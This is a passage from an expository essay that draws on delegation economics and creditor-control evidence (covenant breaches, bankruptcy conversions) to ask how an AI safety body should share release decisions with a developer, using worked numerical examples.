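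In the model, an agency searches for something worth regulating, such as a harmful pollutant, and finds it with a probability that depends on its effort. It then decides how strict to make the rule. An agency that puts k times as much weight on the benefits of regulation as the president does will search harder, because it cares more about what it may find. It will also make the rule k times as strict as the president wants.

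Suppose an agency that shares the president's preferences has a 20% chance of finding a pollutant, a rule of the right strictness is worth 100 to her, and the cost of searching rises with the square of effort. The model then gives the following outcomes.

| Who searches | Who sets the rule | Chance of finding the pollutant | Value of the rule to the president | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
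| Agency with her preferences | The same agency | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Agency with k = 1.5 | The same agency | 45% | 75 | 34 |
| Agency with k = 2 | The same agency | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Agency with k = 1.5 | Reviewer with her preferences | 40% | 100 | 40 |

If the agency has the final say, the president does best with k = 1.5. At k = 2 the agency finds a great deal, but its rules are so strict that they are worth nothing to her. She does even better if the biased agency searches and a reviewer decides. The agency then searches slightly less because it won't get the rule it wants, but the reviewer chooses the right rule.

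This arrangement fails if the agency hides evidence. Suppose the benefit of a rule is equally likely to be high or low, and the high benefit is twice the low one. According to Bubb and Warren's formula, the agency will reveal everything it learns only if its weight on the benefits is no more than 1.25 times the reviewer's. An agency whose weight was 1.5 times the reviewer's would hide a finding that the benefit was low, hoping for a stricter rule. A biased agency also has little reason to look for existing rules that are too strict. Similarly, a safety body full of worried people might search hard for dangers but much less hard for evidence that an old hold was no longer necessary.

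An agency can also lose power through zeal. In 1969 President Nixon set out to revive the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Senator Ted Stevens later told a nominee for its chair that he hoped to see him become "a real zealot in terms of consumer affairs". By the late 1970s the agency was proposing to restrict television advertising to children, and the backlash led Congress to curtail the agency's power. Bubb and Warren offer such histories as illustrations and do not claim to have tested their theory against other explanations.

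An adviser who shares the decision-maker's goals can also work harder because he holds a different opinion. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) consider a decision-maker who relies on an adviser to investigate. Both want the decision to match the facts, but they start with different guesses about them. Suppose a manager has to set a budget to match an unknown need, and the loss is the square of the error. Her guess and the adviser's each have a variance of 1, and the error in a study would also have a variance of 1.

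- An adviser who shares her guess expects a loss of 1 without the study and 0.5 with it, a gain of 0.5.
- An adviser whose guess is higher by 1 expects a loss of 2 without the study, because he thinks she will set the budget too low. With the study, both of them move halfway towards its result, which halves their disagreement, and he expects a loss of 0.75. His gain is 1.25.

The adviser who disagrees has two and a half times as much to gain from the study, because he expects the evidence to persuade her, just as she expects it to persuade him. But he may withhold results that weaken his case, since he can claim that he found nothing, though he cannot fake a result. Che and Kartik show that a sensible decision-maker is therefore suspicious when he reports nothing, which gives him another reason to find something he can show her. They conclude that a small difference of opinion is always better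 than none.

A difference in preferences is less useful than a difference in beliefs. An adviser who wants a bigger budget regardless of need has no reason to expect a study to support him. In one of Che and Kartik's numerical examples, the decision-maker is worse off with an adviser whose preferences differ slightly from her own than with one who shares them, and benefits only when the difference is large. So a reviewer who believes that a model is dangerous may investigate better than one who merely bears more of the blame if it is.

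Che and Kartik also find that giving the adviser the decision makes him work less. He no longer has to persuade anyone, and if he finds nothing he can act on his original guess. This counts against giving a pessimistic safety body the final decision, at least if the aim is to make it investigate. Bubb and Warren's agency, by contrast, works harder when it has the final decision, because it cannot act until it finds evidence. Which model fits better depends on whether the body can hold a release without evidence.

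Whether a hostile or a friendly official works harder depends on what the people under investigation want. *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (Prendergast, 2007) compares officials who sympathise with their clients with officials who do not. A patient wants heart surgery only if he needs it, so a doctor who cares about him will try to diagnose him correctly. A tax cheat does not want an accurate investigation, so an inspector who sympathised with him would have little reason to be thorough.

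Complaints strengthen the case for hostile officials, because clients complain about mistakes that hurt them but not about others. To apply the argument in Prendergast's model to AI, suppose a release is worth 1 to a developer whether or not the model is harmful. The developer's complaints get 60% of needless holds reversed, but other people catch only 20% of wrong releases. A reviewer's extra care would spare the developer the 40% of needless holds that would have stood, but it would also block the 80% of wrong releases that would have slipped through. On balance the developer loses from an accurate review, so a reviewer who sympathised with the developer would not try very hard. If a harmful release would ruin the developer, however, it would want an accurate review as much as anyone, and a sympathetic reviewer would be the better choice.

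Employers struggle to recruit people with the right bias when they cannot see it. Prendergast finds that jobs that call for a bias can attract both the people best suited to them and the people worst suited, because both groups care enough about the decisions to accept the job. A safety body that needed sceptical reviewers might therefore also attract people who were keen to approve models with little scrutiny.

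An employer can also use a contract, instead of bias, to get an effortful and honest report. *Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) shows that a suitable contract can induce an adviser to gather the information the employer wants and report it truthfully, even if the employer can't observe the research or its results. This works best when the information is easy to get or when the employer can impose large penalties. Such a contract may be difficult to use for AI releases, because if a model is never released, nobody finds out what it would have done.

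### A biased body or a one-sided power

Some of these benefits do not require a biased body. Suppose the developer with the 9.2% cut-off faces a neutral body that can stop a release but cannot order one. A model is then released only if both agree, which happens only when its risk is below 1%, the correct cut-off. The comparison of losses is therefore a reason to prefer a cautious body to a lax developer, but not to a neutral body. The neutral body's power to block releases is enough as long as the developer errs towards release. If the developer instead holds back harmless models, the body cannot make it release them.

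The argument about effort is a reason to involve somebody with a stake or a strong opinion, but that person need not make the decision. A neutral body could hire sceptical investigators, and perhaps enthusiastic ones too, since sceptics have little reason to look for evidence that a model is safe.

Deterrence and Rogoff's argument are different, because both require a body to do something that a neutral one would refuse to do when the time came. A neutral body will not waste value just to keep a threat credible, so a credible threat requires a biased body, a binding rule, or a punishment that wastes little. *The Disciplinary Role of Debt and Equity Contracts* recommends the last of these for firms. It argues that investors should use whichever disciplinary action wastes the least value, and that shareholders should get control when that action is replacing the manager.

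The power to require safeguards can also replace a bias toward caution. Suppose a model has a 0.8% risk of serious harm, and safeguards would cut that to 0.1% but add a loss of 0.2. A neutral body that can only release or hold the model will release it without safeguards, since the expected loss is about 0.79 from releasing it and 0.99 from holding it. The developer expects this and leaves the safeguards out, because it would bear the whole 0.2 and gain only about 0.07 from its own share of the reduced harm. If the body were biased toward caution and held any model with a risk above 0.5%, the developer would add the safeguards to get the model released. But a neutral body with the power to require safeguards would order them, and the total expected loss would fall to about 0.30.

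Even a neutral body with a one-sided power changes behaviour in unintended ways. In *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007) model an overseer that can only veto an agency's new rules and can see only some of the agency's work. Oversight can improve the rules, but the agency puts too much effort into the work the overseer can see and too little into the rest. A developer under such a body might produce longer test reports and spend less time on careful engineering that no report would show.

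## When the party taking control knows less than the one it replaces

The neutral body in the earlier examples did well partly because it knew each model's risk as exactly as the developer did. Receiving parties seldom know that much. A developer has built the model and run most of its tests, and a borrower's managers know better than the bank where the borrower's money will go. The damage from this ignorance depends partly on whether the receiving party's judgement replaces the original decision-maker's or is added to it.

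### Adding a second reviewer

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares ways of organising people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from everyone in the chain, while in a polyarchy it needs approval from only one person.

Suppose a developer passes 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. An equally able reviewer, whose mistakes are independent of the developer's, then examines the models the developer passed. Together they release 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the safe models and 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the dangerous ones. If the reviewer instead approved half of the models at random, they would release 45% of the safe models and 10% of the dangerous ones.

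The table gives the total loss for 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous. As before, a wrong release adds 99 to the loss and a wrong hold adds 1.

| Who decides | Safe models released | Dangerous models released | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 90% | 20% | 494 |
| Developer and able reviewer must both approve | 81% | 4% | 265 |
| Developer or able reviewer may approve | 99% | 36% | 723 |
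| Developer and random reviewer must both approve | 45% | 10% | 737 |
| Random reviewer alone | 50% | 50% | 1,480 |

The random reviewer does not separate safe models from dangerous ones, although it blocks far more than the able reviewer and would look stricter to an outsider who counted only holds. The developer alone passes safe models at 4.5 times the rate of dangerous ones. That ratio is still 4.5 after the random review, but rises to about 20 after the able review. The last row shows why an ignorant receiving party should not replace the developer's judgement with its own if it can avoid it.

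Random approval is never the best policy for a reviewer who knows nothing. Its loss of 737 is the average of the loss from approving everything the developer passes (494) and the loss from holding everything (980), so one of those two policies must be at least as good. The better one depends on what share of the models the developer passes are dangerous. In this example, four of the 886 are, or about 0.45%, which is below the 1% cut-off, so the reviewer should approve them all. If 100 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, 20 of the 830 that passed would be dangerous, or 2.4%, and the reviewer should hold them all.

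In practice, reviewers often make the same mistakes as the people they review. Suppose the able reviewer copies the verdict in the developer's test report half the time. Together, the two then release 85.5% of the safe models and 12% of the dangerous ones, for a loss of about 380. A reviewer who always copied would add nothing. A less able reviewer who works independently, passing 85% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones, would reduce the loss to about 349. If both parties use the same prompts, both will miss a dangerous capability that appears only under unusual prompts. A safety body with modest skills may therefore gain more from running different tests than from repeating the developer's tests more carefully.

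The party that takes control is often a committee, which must also decide how many members have to agree. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies this choice together with the cost of extra evaluation. With three independent people as able as the developer, requiring two approvals would release 97.2% of safe models and 10.4% of dangerous ones, for a loss of 233 per 1,000 models. Requiring all three would release 72.9% and 0.8%, for a loss of 281. The majority rule is better here, but unanimity would be much better if 50 of the 1,000 models were dangerous. Compared with requiring both of two people to approve, a majority of three reduces the loss by about 32 per 1,000 models, so the third opinion is worth having only if it costs less than about 0.03 per model.

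### Formal authority without real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A reviewer who approves whatever the developer passes has only formal authority. In the paper's model, a principal and an agent have to choose one project, or none, from several that look alike at first. Each can investigate, and the harder they work, the more likely they are to learn what every project is worth. An investigation that fails reveals nothing. Some projects are so bad that neither party would pick one without knowing what it was worth.

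Suppose the principal has formal authority. If she is informed, she picks the option she prefers. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, since she expects it to be better than doing nothing and could easily pick something worse herself. The agent then has real authority, although the principal could overrule him at any time.

A principal who investigates more gets her own way more often, but she also discourages the agent. Suppose she values her favourite project at 100 and his at 60. If she never investigates, he becomes informed 80% of the time and she gets 48 on average. At a cost of 20, she can have a 50% chance of becoming informed herself. If he kept working as hard as before, her average would rise by 26 to 74, which would justify the cost. But he now expects her to ignore his proposal half the time, so he works half as hard and becomes informed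 only 40% of the time. Her average rises only to 62, or 42 after the cost, which is less than the 48 she would get without investigating.

A superior can't simply promise to leave a subordinate alone, because if he believed her and worked hard, she would gain by investigating after all. Aghion and Tirole note that promising to spend the time playing golf would not work either. They conclude that a superior can benefit from having too many subordinates to check, because the overload makes her promise believable.

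This loss of initiative occurs when nobody knows in advance what the right action is. When everyone knows what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, Aghion and Tirole expect closer checks to improve behaviour. So a safety body should lose little by checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised. But if it regularly redesigns the developer's safeguards, the developer may put less thought into them.

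An uninformed principal does not always have to accept what the agent proposes. Aghion and Tirole's result depends on the principal preferring the agent's favourite project to no project. If some of the agent's possible proposals would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until he gives her evidence that rules those out. This is closer to the position of a safety body, which can hold an AI model until the developer shows that it is safe enough. But in the economic model, the principal can verify hard evidence instantly and without effort. A safety body needs some competence of its own to tell good evidence from a convincing report.

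Time pressure makes a cursory review more likely. For example, a product that will be obsolete in 12 months might earn the principal 60 a month with the agent's version, or 100 a month with a better one. Investigating delays the product by a month and has a 30% chance of finding the better version. Accepting now brings 720 and investigating first brings 792 on average, so she investigates. If the product has only three months left, the figures are 180 and 144, so she approves the agent's version without investigating. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without working it out formally, that an agent whose project she would dislike might delay his proposal to get this result. She might then treat a late proposal as a warning sign.

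The agent can also keep the principal ignorant by withholding what he already knows. Suppose he gets only 30% of his full benefit when she picks her favourite, and he has a 50% chance of becoming informed. If she has formal authority, he won't give her information that makes her investigation easier, because he has more to lose from her interference than to gain from her help. If he had formal authority instead, he would share it, since she could then only help him. A trigger that takes power away from a developer may therefore cut off information just when the receiving party needs it. This is a particular concern for a body such as the SSC, which depends on the company for much of what it knows.

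An intermediate arrangement lets the agent start without approval and lets the principal stop the project later. She loses something by doing so, so she intervenes only when she discovers that a great deal is at stake. The agent keeps more initiative than he would if he needed prior approval, and the principal keeps more control than under full delegation. The power to withdraw a released model works this way, but it is a poor substitute for prior approval if the harm would be done before anyone noticed it.

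### Deciding on an expert's advice

A receiving party that knows little can ask the original decision-maker for advice and then decide for itself. Dessein (2002) finds that leaving the decision to the better-informed party is better than asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest between the two is not too large relative to the receiving party's uncertainty.

A standard textbook model shows why. Suppose an AI system needs between 10 and 30 weeks of safety testing, with every length in that range equally likely. The developer knows the right length but wants to test for two weeks less. The safety body doesn't know the right length and can't check what the developer tells it. Its loss is the square of the difference between the actual and right lengths.

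If the body believed any figure the developer gave, the developer would name one two weeks too low. Once the body learned to add two weeks, the developer would subtract four, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. The developer can credibly say only whether the model needs more or less than 24 weeks. The body then chooses the middle of the range, which is 17 weeks for the lower range and 27 for the higher. A developer whose model needs exactly 24 weeks would like the body to choose 22, which is five weeks from either choice, so it has no reason to lie.

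The body's average loss is about 33 if it decides without advice, 12 if it decides using this vague advice, and 4 if it lets the developer decide. The developer's bias does less harm than the vagueness that the bias causes. But if the developer wanted to test for six weeks less than the body did, none of its advice would be credible. The average loss would then be 36 from delegating and still 33 from deciding alone, so the body should decide alone. If the right length could be anywhere between 10 and 50 weeks, the loss from deciding alone would rise to 133, and delegating would again be better.

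The squared loss penalizes two weeks too few and two weeks too many equally, which is hard to accept when a wrong release does 99 times as much harm as a wrong hold. The advantage of delegation also disappears if the only choice is to release or hold. The developer in the running example will recommend release whenever the risk is below 9.2%. A body that knows nothing else can follow this advice, which amounts to delegating, or ignore it. It should follow the advice only if the models the developer recommends releasing have an average risk below 1%.

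Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because an expert who fears a veto proposes what will pass, so the principal learns less about the facts from the proposal. The result is a warning for safety bodies, most of which have little more than a veto. The earlier finding that a neutral body's veto stops every model above the 1% cut-off depends on the body being able to see the risk. But conflicts over releasing an AI model may well be extreme, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

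Dessein identifies cases in which the principal does best to delegate to an intermediary. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a minister who keeps the decision but hears a junior official's advice only through an intermediary, a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official's filtering can make the junior official more willing to reveal information. For some degrees of conflict, the minister does better this way than by delegating, which reverses Dessein's result.

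### Strong rights for a lender that learns later

Lenders usually know less than the firm's managers, yet they often receive strict covenants and then tend to give up the rights those covenants grant. When the two sides renegotiate, the lender almost always relaxes a restriction in return for something such as a higher interest rate, and hardly ever pays the firm to accept a new restriction. *Design and Renegotiation of Debt Covenants* (Gârleanu and Zwiebel, 2003) explains both the strict covenants and their later relaxation by the lender having less information.

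In the model, a founder borrows money for a project and may later have a chance to expand it. Expansion creates value in a good state and destroys value in a bad one, and both sides can see which state they are in. In either state, expansion also shifts some money from the lender to the founder, for example by making the firm riskier. Only the founder knows how much, though the lender can find out at a cost.

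Suppose the amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the good state has a 70% probability, and finding out the amount and renegotiating cost 5 in total. A lender with the right to block the expansion does so in the bad state without investigating. In the good state, the lender has to investigate and renegotiate before the firm can expand. If the founder has the right to expand, they renegotiate only in the bad state. Founder control therefore costs less on average, at 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 compared with 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 under lender control. If both sides knew the amount from the start, every founder would keep control.

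Because the lender does not know how much each founder can shift, it charges every founder who keeps control for that group's average shift. A founder who could shift only 1 would pay for much more than she could take, so she does better by giving the lender the right to block in return for a cheaper loan. In this example, founders who can shift less than 6 give up control and those who can shift more keep it. Founders who keep control can shift between 6 and 10, or 8 on average, so a founder who could shift exactly 6 would overpay by 2 if she kept control. Giving it up would also cost her 2, the difference between 3.5 and 1.5.

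The lender therefore gets the right to block in 60% of loans and waives it in 70% of those, or 42% of all loans. The founder keeps control in 40% of loans and later accepts payment not to expand in 30% of those, or 12% of all loans. If the lender had known the amount from the start, it would never have had a blocking right to waive. In the 2009 published version, Garleanu and Zwiebel say the tighter covenants fit the empirical evidence well.

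The argument supports giving broad powers to an uninformed party, provided that it will investigate later and often give up control. A safety body with a general power to hold back models would not have to study every model in advance. It could wait until a model met a trigger and the developer asked for permission to release it. But it would waste effort if most of the models that met the trigger turned out to be harmless.

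Gârleanu and Zwiebel's lender knows whether expansion is worthwhile overall and is unsure only of its own loss, while a safety body may not know whether a release would do more good than harm. The lender also has a reason to investigate and to give up control that a safety body lacks, because it can charge for a waiver.

Learning more about a borrower can also make the lender less willing to close the firm. Roberts and Sufi note that news of a borrower's decline can lead to renegotiation when closing the firm would waste value. In *Monitoring, Liquidation, and Security Design*, Repullo and Suarez (1998) ask what would make an informed lender carry out its threat to liquidate. Their answer helps explain why banks usually insist on collateral and a first claim on the firm's assets.

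Suppose a firm owes 45 to a bank and 45 to other lenders, and closing it would raise 30. The firm has a 90% chance of repaying everyone if the founder works hard and a 25% chance if she doesn't. Otherwise it repays nobody. Only the bank can see how hard she works. If the bank is repaid first, it gets 30 by closing the firm. It expects about 11 from waiting if she has been idle and about 41 if she has worked hard, so it closes the firm only if she has been idle. If the bank were repaid last, it would get nothing from a closure, so it would always wait and the founder would have no reason to fear closure if she was idle. By the same reasoning, the members of a safety body are more likely to act on what they learn if they keep their pay and seats after a halt. Repullo and Suarez also point out that an informed lender might collude with the firm at the expense of the other lenders.

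### Keeping control when giving it up would pay

The parties in these models give up control whenever they benefit from doing so. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) used a game based on Aghion and Tirole's model to test whether people do the same. A principal and an agent saw 36 cards on a screen and had to choose one. One card lay face up and was worth 10 points to each of them. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was best for the principal, one was best for the agent, and the rest were worth nothing.

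1. The principal kept the right to choose the card or gave it to the agent for that round.
2. Each player privately chose a probability of learning what all the cards were worth. A higher probability cost more: 50% cost about 6 points and 100% cost 25.
3. The player without control recommended a card.
4. The player with control chose one.

Each player earned 40 points from their own best card. The researchers varied how much each earned from the other's best card. Theory predicted that the principal should always give up control when she earned 35 points from the agent's best card and always keep it when she earned 20. Each principal played ten rounds, with a randomly chosen partner each time.

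| Principal's points from the agent's best card | Agent's points from the principal's best card | Predicted to give up control | Gave up control | Principal's average earnings with control | Principal's average earnings without control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 0% | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | 100% | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | 100% | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

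In the last two rows, principals who gave up control earned about 30% and 45% more than those who kept it. Because principals chose whether to give it up, part of the gap might reflect differences between those who did and those who didn't. Fehr and colleagues therefore asked principals how hard they expected the agent to work. Based on those expectations, giving up control would have raised principals' expected earnings in 68% of the third-row cases in which they kept it, and in 92% of the fourth-row cases. Inexperience explains only part of the reluctance. In a version with 50 rounds and a larger reward for giving up control, principals gave it up in only 56.5% of the last 25 rounds.

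Principals seem to have disliked being overruled by their agents. An overruled principal earned as much as one who had learned nothing and whose agent chose the same card, but she was less likely to give up control in the next round. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people may want to avoid regret. A principal who knew which card was best for her but had given away the right to choose it could blame herself.

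The results support Aghion and Tirole's account of real authority. Players who had control but no information followed the other player's recommendation about 95% of the time. Control also changed how hard people worked by more than the theory predicted. Those who had it worked harder than was in their interest, and 30% to 50% of those without it chose not to investigate at all, although a little effort would almost always have benefited them. A party that takes control may therefore be wrong to expect the original decision-maker to keep supplying information.

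Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people value control for its own sake. In one of their ten games, a successful project paid the principal 220 points if she ran it and 190 if the agent did. A failed project paid her 100 in either case. Whoever ran the project chose and paid for its chance of success. The principal stated the lowest chance of success she would accept from the agent in return for giving up control.

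Suppose she would choose a 50% chance for herself at a cost of 25, which would leave her with either 195 or 75, an average of 135. If she demands at least a 60% chance from the agent, she will give up control only for a gamble that pays 190 or 100 and averages 154. Her demand might reflect her attitude to risk or to the agent's earnings rather than a love of control. So the researchers later showed her the same two gambles, without mentioning control or where the gambles came from, and asked what certain sum she would accept instead of each. If she valued the second gamble more highly, the difference was the value she placed on control.

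On average, principals valued the gamble without control 16.7% more highly than the one with it, and 83% of them put a positive price on control. The average price was positive in all ten games and roughly doubled when the payoffs doubled. It was also higher when the two players' interests were closer, which was unexpected because some political scientists hold that power over others requires a conflict of interest. This finding suggests that a receiving party might hold on to control even when it and the original decision-maker want much the same thing.

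Most participants in both experiments were students in Zurich. They earned about $35 on average in the main sessions of the first experiment and about $80 in the second, so even the doubled stakes were small. The principals had control from the start rather than gaining it through a trigger, and nobody outside the game could be harmed. The principals also didn't have to justify their choices to a court, a board or the public. Fear of blame might lead an official who has to justify decisions to keep control or to hand it back. Professional lenders, at least, often waive their rights when a borrower offers something in return.

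A safety body gets no such payment, so it would be unwise to assume it will return control unprompted once the reason for a hold has gone. A hold could expire on a fixed date unless the body gave reasons for renewing it. But then any missed deadline would end the hold, which is dangerous when a wrong release does far more harm than a wrong hold. In those cases, a safer rule would be for the deadline to start a review by people who did not impose the hold and would not lose any control by ending it.

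## What creditors do with firms they control: evidence from loans and bankruptcies

Lenders gain power over firms often enough for economists to study how they use it. Lenders that were too harsh would shrink or close firms that were worth more left alone. Lenders that lacked know-how would cut the wrong parts of a firm or leave it badly run. Both faults are hard to measure because most firms that fall under a lender's control were already in trouble, so comparing them with healthy firms would make inherited problems look like the lender's doing. The more convincing studies compare them with similar firms that escaped the lender's control narrowly or by chance.

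### Spending cuts after a covenant breach

Chava and Roberts studied loans to more than a thousand American companies between 1994 and 2005. Each loan had a covenant requiring the borrower to keep its net worth or its current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term liabilities) above a set level. Among borrowers with a current-ratio covenant, average quarterly investment fell from 8.6% of the capital stock in the two years before a breach to 5.1% in the year after it.

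Part of this fall would have happened anyway, since a firm in decline usually has fewer good projects. To isolate the lender's influence, Chava and Roberts used the fact that a firm's prospects change gradually as its net worth falls, while the lender's rights change all at once when net worth falls below the agreed level. They adjusted for each firm's distance from that level, then repeated the analysis using only firms close to it. Both methods gave nearly the same result. A breach reduced quarterly investment by about 1% of the capital stock, or 13% of what the firm had been investing.

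A cut like this can raise or lower a firm's value. Suppose a manager who enjoys running a big company starts ten projects that cost 10 each. Seven will return 12 each and three will return 8. A lender adds 6 to the firm's value if it stops the three bad projects and removes 6 if it stops three of the good ones, but spending falls by 30% either way. Chava and Roberts caution against interpreting the fall in investment as good or bad.

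They examined which firms cut investment the most. The table shows the fall in quarterly investment as a percentage of the capital stock.

| Larger cuts | Fall | Smaller cuts | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers new to the lender | 1.7% | Borrowers with a long-time lender | 0.2% |
| Loans from a single lender | 2.3% | Loans from a large group of lenders | 0.3% |
| Firms with a lot of cash | 2.1% | Firms with little cash | 0.2% |

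Chava and Roberts conclude that lenders intervene most where managers are most likely to misuse money. The figures for cash support this conclusion, because a lender that only feared for its loan would worry more about firms with little cash. But the figures for new borrowers could also mean that lenders who know little about a firm cut its spending across the board because they can't tell the good projects from the bad ones.

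Some evidence also points to the motive behind liquidation bias. Commercial lenders told Chava and Roberts that a breach can lead them to steer firms away from growth projects and towards reliable short-term income, as one would expect of a lender that gets no share of the growth. In 2003 the restaurant company Chart House Enterprises put off remodelling its restaurants while it negotiated with lenders that had waived a breach. It is unknown whether the remodelling would have paid for itself.

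Some of the fall in investment may have little to do with lenders' discretion. Riskier companies often borrow under covenants that impose fixed restrictions once the firm crosses a threshold, but leave shareholders in control. Bräuning, Ivashina and Ozdagli (2023), in *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects*, found that investment also drops suddenly when firms trigger these covenants. If a rule written years earlier can have this effect, the drop in investment is weak evidence of what a lender wants once it is in control.

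### Performance after a breach

Nini and colleagues also measured how firms performed after a breach. They found 4,412 new breaches in the reports that listed companies file with the American securities regulator. They compared the firms in breach with other firms whose profits, debts and market value had followed a similar path.

Few of these firms closed. About 7% of firms newly in breach dropped out of the data within a year because of financial distress, compared with 3% of other firms. After Nini and colleagues allowed for the weaker finances of the firms in breach, the gap was only 1 to 1.5 percentage points. Lenders had thousands of opportunities to close firms and mostly didn't take them, which is evidence against a strong bias towards closure.

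Lenders did seem to get managers replaced. Among the larger companies with available data, about 1.5% of chief executives were forced out in each quarter before a breach, 3% in the quarter of the breach, and nearly 4% in the quarter after. Nini and colleagues could not observe what the lenders asked for, so the evidence that lenders influenced the dismissals is largely their timing. The firms had been doing worse for at least a year before the breach, yet the rate of dismissals stayed flat until then. Dismissals rose by a similar amount at the breaching firms that investors valued more highly, which were the furthest from insolvency.

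The firms then recovered. Over the next year, their operating cash flow as a share of assets rose by 2.7 percentage points more than at comparable firms. This is a large gain, because the median firm's cash flow was only 2.8% of assets at the time of the breach. An investor who bought shares in the month a firm reported its breach would have earned 4% more than a benchmark of similar risk in the first year, and 11% more over two years.

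The share prices are the better test of bias, because shareholders own whatever is left after the firm pays its lenders. If lenders had protected themselves by making firms give up profitable opportunities, shareholders would have borne most of the cost. In the 2012 published version of their study, Nini and colleagues conclude that creditors' actions raise the value of the average firm in breach.

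The evidence on shares is weaker than that on cash flow. The first-year gain narrowly fails the stricter of two statistical tests, and after five years the total gain is no longer distinguishable from zero. The gains were also measured against general market returns rather than those of firms that had narrowly avoided a breach. And the average can rise even when lenders do considerable harm to some firms. If lenders add 10 to the value of seven firms in ten and take 10 away from the other three, the average still rises by 4.

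### Which plants lose workers

A firm's total spending doesn't show whether it made its cuts in the right places. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms*, by Ersahin, Irani and Le, addresses this with Census Bureau records of individual factories, shops and offices from 1996 to 2009. The records cover about 2 million establishment-years (one site in one year).

Employment at firms in breach fell by about 4 percentage points relative to similar firms. Ersahin and colleagues cite earlier estimates that firms in more serious financial trouble cut far more jobs, 27% after defaulting on bonds and 50% after filing for bankruptcy.

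In one of the main comparisons, employment fell by 9.0 percentage points at sites outside the firm's main lines of business and by 2.6 points at sites within them. Firms were also more likely to close sites outside their main lines.

Ersahin and colleagues could also estimate productivity for factories, by comparing each factory's output with what its workers, equipment and materials would normally produce. Employment fell by 14.3 percentage points at factories that were less productive than others in their industry, but the researchers could not detect any fall at the more productive ones.

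Ersahin and colleagues then divided the factories by risk, using how widely profit margins varied within each industry. Firms made cuts at the riskier factories, as one would expect if lenders wanted to protect their loans. But when the researchers considered risk and productivity together, they found that employment fell by 16.2 points at factories that were both risky and unproductive, with no clear fall at any others. This is some of the best evidence against a general bias, because a lender that cared only about safety would also have cut back risky factories that were productive. However, the measure of risk is crude because it gives every factory in an industry the same score.

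The managers might have made these cuts without pressure from creditors. To check, Ersahin and colleagues looked at firms that had renegotiated their loans. Employment fell by 6.5 to 9 percentage points at firms whose new loans limited capital spending for the first time, but did not clearly fall at firms whose new loans added no such limit. In a plain-language summary, *How Creditors Affect Resource Allocation at Firms in Technical Default* (2017), they take this as a sign that creditors required the cuts.

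The managers, rather than the creditors, may have chosen which factories to cut. A lender can limit a firm's total budget and let the managers, who know the factories, decide where to save. In that case, the results would show that managers already knew which sites were weak but acted only under pressure. Cuts tended to be larger where the main lenders knew the industry, which suggests that lenders contributed some knowledge of their own, but experienced lenders may simply be more confident about insisting on cuts.

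### When a judge forces a firm to liquidate

Bankruptcy is a harder test, because the firm may close. An American firm that hopes to survive usually files under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code, which lets it keep operating while it negotiates with its creditors. A judge can convert the case to Chapter 7, under which a trustee sells everything. Creditors often request the conversion, arguing that they would recover more from a liquidation.

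Bernstein, Colonnelli and Iverson (2019), in *Asset Allocation in Bankruptcy*, followed 129,000 sites belonging to 28,000 bankrupt firms. They recorded whether anyone was using each site five years later, including new occupants in a different line of business. Simply comparing liquidated firms with the rest would be misleading, because the liquidated firms were probably weaker to begin with. But courts assign cases to judges at random, and some judges convert more cases to liquidation than others, which allows a fairer comparison.

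Suppose one judge converts 40 of every 100 cases to liquidation, another converts 30, and each firm has one building. Because cases are assigned at random, the two judges' firms should be alike on average. If the first judge's firms have two fewer occupied buildings per 100 five years later, the ten additional liquidations must account for the difference, so each one reduced the chance that a building was in use by 20 percentage points on average. The method measures the effect only on borderline firms, whose fate depended on the judge, and not on firms that every judge would have closed.

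Bernstein and colleagues estimated that liquidation made a site 17.4% less likely to be in use after five years. Where there were many potential users nearby, new occupants moved in and liquidation made no difference, but where there were few, liquidated sites were more than 30% less likely to be in use. The gap was also larger in areas where small businesses had trouble borrowing.

An empty building is not always a waste, because little changes if a bankrupt shop closes and an identical one opens in the next street. Bernstein and colleagues therefore looked separately at areas with few vacant buildings, where space was presumably valuable, and found an effect of about the same size. They also checked whether reorganised firms were keeping buildings that others could use better. If this were common, liquidation should have increased the use of buildings where there were many potential occupants,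 but it did not.

The study is stronger evidence that forced liquidation can be harmful than that creditors choose it too often. The judge decided whether to liquidate, and the data cover only real estate and jobs. Creditors that pushed for liquidation may have recovered more money that way, even if the building then stood empty for years.

### Lenders that a sale would repay in full

Whether creditors choose closure too often depends partly on which creditor is choosing. Ayotte and Morrison (2009), in *Creditor Control and Conflict in Chapter 11*, found that creditors had extensive control over large businesses that filed for Chapter 11 in 2001. A firm was significantly more likely to be sold if its secured lenders were oversecured, meaning their collateral was worth more than their loans. A sale was much less likely if the collateral was worth less than the loans, or if the firm had no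 secured debt.

Suppose a bankrupt firm would fetch 70 in a quick sale. If it reorganised, it would be worth 100 or 50 with equal probability. The average is 75, so reorganisation is better overall. The firm owes 60 to a secured lender, which is paid first, and 40 to other creditors.

| | Secured lender | Other creditors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick sale | 60 | 10 | 70 |
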